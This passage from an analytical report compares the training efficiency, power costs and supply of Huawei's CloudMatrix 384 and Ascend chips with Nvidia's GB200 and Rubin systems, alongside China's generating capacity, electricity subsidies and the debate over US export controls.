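Training demands more of a large system than serving does, because all the chips have to exchange results at every step and a single slow one can hold up the rest. Engineers measure efficiency as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the hardware's peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 percent, but notes that the share tends to fall as models grow, because chips spend more time communicating and waiting for each other.

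Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) reports an MFU of 30.0 percent on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9 percent on 4,000 before the engineers improved the software. These were probably not CloudMatrix systems, which use the Ascend 910C. At 30 percent of their peak, 6,000 910Cs would deliver about 1,400 PFLOPS, but the reported training speed of 1.46 million tokens per second needed only about 340. That estimate assumes about six operations for each of the 39 billion parameters the model uses per token.

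A result that definitely comes from the CloudMatrix 384 appeared in July 2026. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on additional material. They got an MFU of 11.67 percent with the standard open-source set-up and 34.22 percent after extensive changes. According to Tom's Hardware, the Shenzhen government said the team used at least 1,000 chips.

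The institute found that communication initially took up 52 percent of the chips' running time. Most of that came from combining partial results and passing data between groups of chips that held different layers of the model. Exchanges between experts, the traffic for which Huawei particularly promotes its network, took only 8 percent of the total. DeepSeek's attention method was another problem because it fetches data from scattered places in memory and leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle.

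These percentages can be used to estimate how much of the lead on paper remains in real work. If the peak is 780 TFLOPS per chip, 384 chips deliver 35 PFLOPS at 11.67 percent and 102 PFLOPS at 34.22 percent. A GB200 NVL72 would need an MFU of 19 percent in BF16 to match the lower figure and 57 percent to match the higher one. If it trained in FP8, it would need 28 percent of its FP8 peak to match the higher figure.

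Nvidia's hardware does not automatically reach a high share of its peak speed either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent of the BF16 peak when training on Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, or 18 percent counting the slow periods after restarts. At 21 percent, a GB200 NVL72 would deliver 38 PFLOPS, slightly more than the CloudMatrix with the standard set-up and far less than the CloudMatrix with the improved one. The two teams trained different models, so this is not a direct test of the hardware, but it suggests that software quality can matter more than the difference in peak speed.

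Cunningham is more pessimistic about Huawei. He estimates that a GB300 trains 8 to 10 times as fast as an Ascend 910C, so a CloudMatrix 384 would do 53 to 67 percent of the work of a 72-GPU GB300 rack. The GB300 is 3.2 times as fast as the 910C when both use BF16, and 6.4 times as fast when the GB300 uses FP8 instead. The rest of the gap presumably reflects communication delays and failures, which he says reduce Huawei's usable performance.

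All the published CloudMatrix evidence here is about further training of an existing model. Training one from scratch takes far more computation and much more time. The food delivery company Meituan trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, but Cunningham points out that each had less than 80 GB of memory, so they can't have been Ascend 910Cs, which have 128 GB. He adds that DeepSeek and another leading Chinese developer, Moonshot, still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Software is one likely reason. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the usual machine-learning frameworks support Huawei's network less well than Nvidia's.

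### Whether more chips can make up for weaker ones

Huang returned to the subject in April 2026 on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who is not the Patel of SemiAnalysis. Patel argued that China's older manufacturing process left it with about a tenth of America's computing power. Huang replied that AI is a parallel computing problem and asked, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free?" He called 7-nanometre chips "plenty good" and compared them to Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. When Patel objected that China's memory was slower, Huang answered that "Huawei is a networking company" and could connect more chips.

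This is essentially SemiAnalysis's argument for the CloudMatrix 384, which uses 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's rack. Huang still had the same commercial interest as in 2025. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, himself an Nvidia shareholder, pointed out a contradiction between Huang's claims that China had plenty of chips and that it had powered data centres standing empty. Mowshowitz asked why they would be empty if chips were plentiful.

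A week later, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a technical reply, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. It compares two hypothetical countries with the same total computing power, one with about 1.5 million mostly strong chips and the other with about 7 million mostly weak ones. It concludes that the country with weaker chips could not train the best models, because they lack short number formats, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

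The objection about memory does not fit the CloudMatrix 384 well, because the arithmetic units in its Ascend 910C chips should spend less time waiting for memory than those in Nvidia's B200. ChinaTalk is right that the 910C has less memory bandwidth, at 3.2 TB/s compared with the B200's 8 TB/s. But the 910C also does less arithmetic, so it has more bandwidth for each PFLOPS of compute. It has 4.1 TB/s per PFLOPS in BF16, compared with 3.2 for the B200, and 2.1 compared with 1.6 in 8-bit formats.

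ChinaTalk also expected slow memory to make response times far too long. In Huawei's own test, the system produced a token for each user every 15 milliseconds, or about 67 per second, which is much faster than people read. At that speed, each chip's total output fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 538.

The argument about networking is partly right. Huawei's system has more network bandwidth per PFLOPS than Nvidia's, so its links are not unusually slow for the chips they serve. But dividing the same job among more chips creates more communication, and the Shenzhen team's 52 percent figure shows how large that overhead can be. ChinaTalk goes further and warns that slow communication can prevent a model from learning properly. In ordinary synchronised training, however, the chips wait for late results before continuing, so slow communication usually just makes training take longer.

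ChinaTalk's strongest objection concerns number formats, although ChinaTalk overstates the B200's dense FP8 speed by a factor of two. Matching the peak speed of one Blackwell GPU takes 3.2 Ascends when both chips use BF16. If the Blackwell uses FP4, matching it takes 6.6 Ascends in INT8 or 12.8 in BF16, and the CloudMatrix has only 5.3 Ascends for each Nvidia GPU. Better software can reduce the time lost to communication but cannot give the 910C faster 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei has started to close this gap with its Ascend 950 chips, which support FP8.

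## What the extra power costs in China and what limits the number of systems

Patel and colleagues argued that the CloudMatrix 384's poor efficiency was acceptable because "China has No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They wrote that China had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid contains. Western AI companies, by contrast, often struggle to find enough electricity for new data centres.

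### Generating capacity

Official figures support the claim about power:

| New generating capacity | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW |
| 2026 | about 270 GW by the end of October | 86 GW planned for the full year |

The Chinese figures for new capacity are differences between published totals. Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) gives 3.89 billion kW at the end of 2025, up 16.1 percent in a year, and Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026) gives 4.16 billion kW ten months later. The power industry's association put the 2025 additions slightly higher, at 550 GW, according to Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*. The US figures come from the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Batteries,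 which store electricity but do not generate it, make up 28 percent of the capacity planned in the US for 2026.

China's growth in power capacity has slowed. The same totals imply that it added about 400 GW in the first ten months of 2025, 50% more than in the same months of 2026.

Capacity also overstates the supply of electricity, because solar panels and wind turbines often stand idle. They provided more than 430 GW of the capacity added in 2025. They made up 47.3 percent of all capacity at the end of that year but generated only 22 percent of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

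Even so, China does not seem to be short of power plants. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦* (2026) reports that the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year earlier. The growing share of solar and wind explains some of the drop. But capacity rose 10.9 percent in a year, while the larger power producers' output rose only 1.8 percent.

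### What one system costs to run

A CloudMatrix 384 running at its full 559 kW all year would use about 4,900 MWh. Tom's Hardware gave an electricity price of $56 per MWh in some Chinese regions in 2025, compared with an average of $90.70 for mainland China in 2022. The table uses both prices and compares the system with enough GB200 NVL72 hardware to reach the same 300 PFLOPS:

| For 300 PFLOPS of dense BF16 compute | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 hardware | Difference |
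|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 559 kW | 242 kW | 317 kW |
| Electricity in a year | 4,897 MWh | 2,117 MWh | 2,780 MWh |
| Cost at $56 per MWh | $274,000 | $119,000 | $156,000 |
| Cost at $90.70 per MWh | $444,000 | $192,000 | $252,000 |

The CloudMatrix 384 reportedly costs about $8 million, according to the Financial Times, which TrendForce cites through another website. At that price, the extra electricity costs 2 to 3 percent of the purchase price each year.

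Huawei's customers pay much more extra for the hardware than for the electricity. Wccftech's *Huawei showcases its NVIDIA GB200 equivalent CloudMatrix AI cluster* puts the CloudMatrix 384's $8 million price at almost three times that of a GB200 NVL72. By that estimate, matching the CloudMatrix's 300 PFLOPS with Nvidia hardware would cost less than $5 million, so the Huawei buyer pays over $3 million more upfront. Five years of extra electricity at $56 per MWh would add about $0.8 million.

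Cooling raises the electricity bill for both systems. Engineers measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. In *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, Yuan Ye (2025) gives a Chinese average of 1.48 and a government target of 1.25 for large sites by 2025. At those ratios, a CloudMatrix 384 would need 700 to 830 kW, and its electricity would cost $343,000 to $406,000 a year at the lower price.

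### Why provinces subsidise the bill

On 4 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, provinces with many data centres. Only sites that use Chinese chips qualify. Several technology companies had complained to regulators that chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon were raising their costs. The Financial Times reported that these chips use 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market.

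With the full 50 percent discount, a company that used 30 to 50 percent more electricity than it would with Nvidia's H20s would pay 65 to 75 percent of the undiscounted H20 bill. A discount of 23 to 33 percent would make the bills equal. The CloudMatrix 384 needs 2.3 times as much power per operation as the GB200 NVL72, so even at half price, its electricity would cost about 15 percent more than the GB200 NVL72's at full price for the same peak speed.

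The complaints show that companies still have to pay for electricity despite the national surplus, contrary to Huang's remark that "energy's free". At $56 per MWh, an operator with 1,000 CloudMatrix systems would pay about $274 million a year for electricity, and a 50 percent discount would shift $137 million of that to local governments. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) argues that the higher consumption is acceptable "when the government covers the bill". The discount also gives companies a reason to choose Chinese chips that is unrelated to the chips' performance.

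### Grid, cooling and location

One thousand CloudMatrix systems would draw 0.56 GW, or 0.70 to 0.83 GW with cooling. That is less than 0.2 percent of the capacity China added in 2025. Based on the output shares above, supplying that power from wind and solar farms would take about 5 GW of capacity, or roughly 1 percent of the 2025 additions.

Those systems would use 4.9 TWh a year before cooling. The International Energy Agency estimated that all Chinese data centres used 100 TWh in 2024, and Yuan Ye reports estimates that they account for 0.9 to 2.7 percent of national electricity consumption. Even several thousand CloudMatrix systems would therefore add little to China's total electricity use.

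Local limits on power and water matter more. China's best wind and solar sites are mainly in the north, while most demand is on the south-eastern coast. Sending power between provinces is expensive, and trading it is difficult. Since 2022, a national programme has encouraged companies to build data centres in the west, near the power. Western sites suit training and other work that can wait, but services that need quick responses mostly stay in the east. The north and west are also dry, and data centres often use a lot of water for cooling. Gansu, one of the provinces that offers the discount, requires data centres to use water more efficiently.

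The PUE target puts little pressure on operators to avoid inefficient chips. All the electricity a processor uses counts as computing power, however little work the processor does, so a building full of CloudMatrix systems can meet the target as easily as one full of Nvidia racks.

Huawei's system is also easier to cool in one respect, because its 559 kW is spread over 16 racks, an average of 35 kW each, whereas Nvidia puts 145 kW into one. Many data centres were not ready for racks above 100 kW when the GB200 appeared, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). The CloudMatrix avoids that problem but takes up much more floor space.

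### Forecasts of chip supply

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis returned to its argument about the shortage of chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, up from 507,000 in 2024. The 2025 total included 653,000 of the 910C, enough for 1,700 CloudMatrix systems if Huawei used them for nothing else.

Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit production in 2026. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks of this memory, and China had obtained about 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million chips. Samsung delivered 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and when they took full effect. Patel and colleagues thought the foreign stacks would run out by the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's main memory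 maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, or 650 to 780 CloudMatrix systems. They estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips with unlimited memory.

Other estimates were lower. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascends in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 in 2025. They saw chip manufacturing as a bottleneck because reportedly less than 50 percent of SMIC's chips were usable, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

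Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compared Huawei's likely output with Nvidia's. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, used a median and a high scenario:

| Ascend chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, without foreign memory | no figure |
| McGuire, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
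| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |

In the high scenario, Huawei produces about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls even as Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia makes more chips and improves them faster. The 2025 figure is reasonable, since at the BF16 speeds used for the earlier comparisons, 800,000 Ascend 910Cs have about 6 percent of the computing power of the 4.5 million Nvidia chips that McGuire assumes.

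McGuire also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks. Both numbers follow from his high scenario, in which 1.8 million Ascend 910Cs fill 4,700 systems and 21.4 million Nvidia chips fill 297,000 racks of 72. The comparison makes Huawei look somewhat weaker than it is, because a CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the BF16 compute of a GB200 NVL72 and the count leaves out about 600 of the much larger Atlas 950 systems, which McGuire lists separately. It also counts every Nvidia chip as part of a 72-chip rack.

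McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis's September report gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. He may have confused the two years. As a result, he describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate for 2025, although SemiAnalysis's estimate is almost the same. His high figure for 2026, however, is generous, at about seven times SemiAnalysis's forecast.

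### What happened in 2026

In September 2026, Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes and that Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use, TechNode reported. If each 910C system has the full 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000, or 59 percent of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. This total does not show how many chips Huawei made in 2026, because it includes systems from both 2025 and 2026 and Huawei also sells the chip in smaller servers. The total is higher than the 200,000 that the US Commerce Department had predicted for all Chinese AI chips in 2025, but some of Huawei's chips may date from 2026.

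Demand was higher than supply. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by August. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that a month later Huawei put off a worldwide launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home.

Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying that the company was still far from meeting domestic demand. Of its newer chips, the Ascend 950PR, mainly for running trained models, was on sale in small numbers. Supernodes with the 950DT, mainly for training, were still in testing, and Xu expected to deliver them in volume around the end of the year. The Ascend 950 systems already in commercial use therefore probably contain the 950PR.

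Memory became scarce, as SemiAnalysis had predicted. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were relying more on the grey market, where memory typically cost several times what foreign buyers paid. Huawei says the Ascend 950 chips use its own types of high-bandwidth memory but has not said where or how the memory is made.

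Reuters also reported that the price of an Ascend 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 in September. If each board carries one chip, this added at least 7.7 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, to the cost of a CloudMatrix 384. At $56 per MWh, that increase would pay for the system's electricity for four years, which supports SemiAnalysis's view that chips are scarcer than power.

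SemiAnalysis was probably too optimistic about manufacturing, however. It expected SMIC to stop holding back Ascend production by the end of 2025. In September 2026 another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said that China's advanced chip factories still could not keep up with demand, according to Huxiu. Huawei needs those factories for its phones as well as its AI chips. Both memory and manufacturing therefore seem to limit the number of systems, and the public figures do not show which limits it more.

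### Whether the efficiency gap has grown

Huawei's newer systems have no public estimate of all-in power like the 559 kW for the CloudMatrix, but the chips give some indication. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, does about 3.5 times as many dense FP8 and FP4 operations per second as the GPU in the GB200, but only 1.6 times as many in BF16. Its maximum power is 2,300 W, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 W for Blackwell GPUs. Operations per watt are therefore 1.5 to 2.1 times as high in FP8 and FP4, but about level or up to 30 percent lower in BF16.

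Huawei would need a similar improvement to stop the gap in 8-bit work from growing. McGuire notes that the Ascend 950 scores lower than the 910C on total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, so it is unlikely to do more 8-bit operations per second. To keep pace with Rubin, Huawei would therefore have to cut each chip's share of the system's power from 1.46 kW to between 0.7 and 1.0 kW. That seems unlikely if SMIC still cannot make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres, as McGuire believes. The gap has probably grown in 8-bit work, though it may not have grown in BF16 work.

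The Ascend 960 system, due in 2027, will also need many more chips than Nvidia's. TechNode gives its speed as 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8 from 4,096 chips, or just under 2 PFLOPS each. A Rubin GPU delivers about 17.5 PFLOPS, so it would take nine Ascend 960s to match one. In 8-bit formats, 3.3 Ascend 910Cs could match one Blackwell GPU. The new optics save about 0.13 kW per chip but do not change the processors' own power needs.

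### Tighter or looser export controls

Supporters and opponents of US export controls both point to Huawei's sales. SemiAnalysis thinks the memory shortage shows that the controls work. It wants the US government to extend them to CXMT and to coordinate better with South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It says that when the United States bans an export, its allies often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese firms use the delay to stockpile equipment.

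McGuire also wants to keep the controls. He estimates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. He argues that because Huawei's output is low, the United States does not need to sell China better chips to compete.

The argument against the controls is that they give Huawei customers it might not otherwise win. In June 2026, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* reported that Huawei and other Chinese firms were overtaking Nvidia in their home market. According to Huxiu, Nvidia told investors in August that its limited access to China was helping competitors attract customers and developers. In September, DeepSeek released tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, which makes it easier to switch. Nvidia has a commercial interest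 in this argument, but losing developers is a real drawback of the controls even if Huawei cannot yet supply everyone.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the computing power China lacks now matters more than the industry it may build later. Chinese policy also makes it hard to predict what looser controls would do. Beijing presses companies to replace Nvidia's products, and the provincial electricity discounts exclude data centres that use them. The United States has allowed limited H200 sales to some Chinese customers since February 2026, but Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had permission to export. In the quarter that ended in July, those H200 sales brought in less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Sales that small cannot supply the computing power McGuire warns about or take many customers from Huawei.
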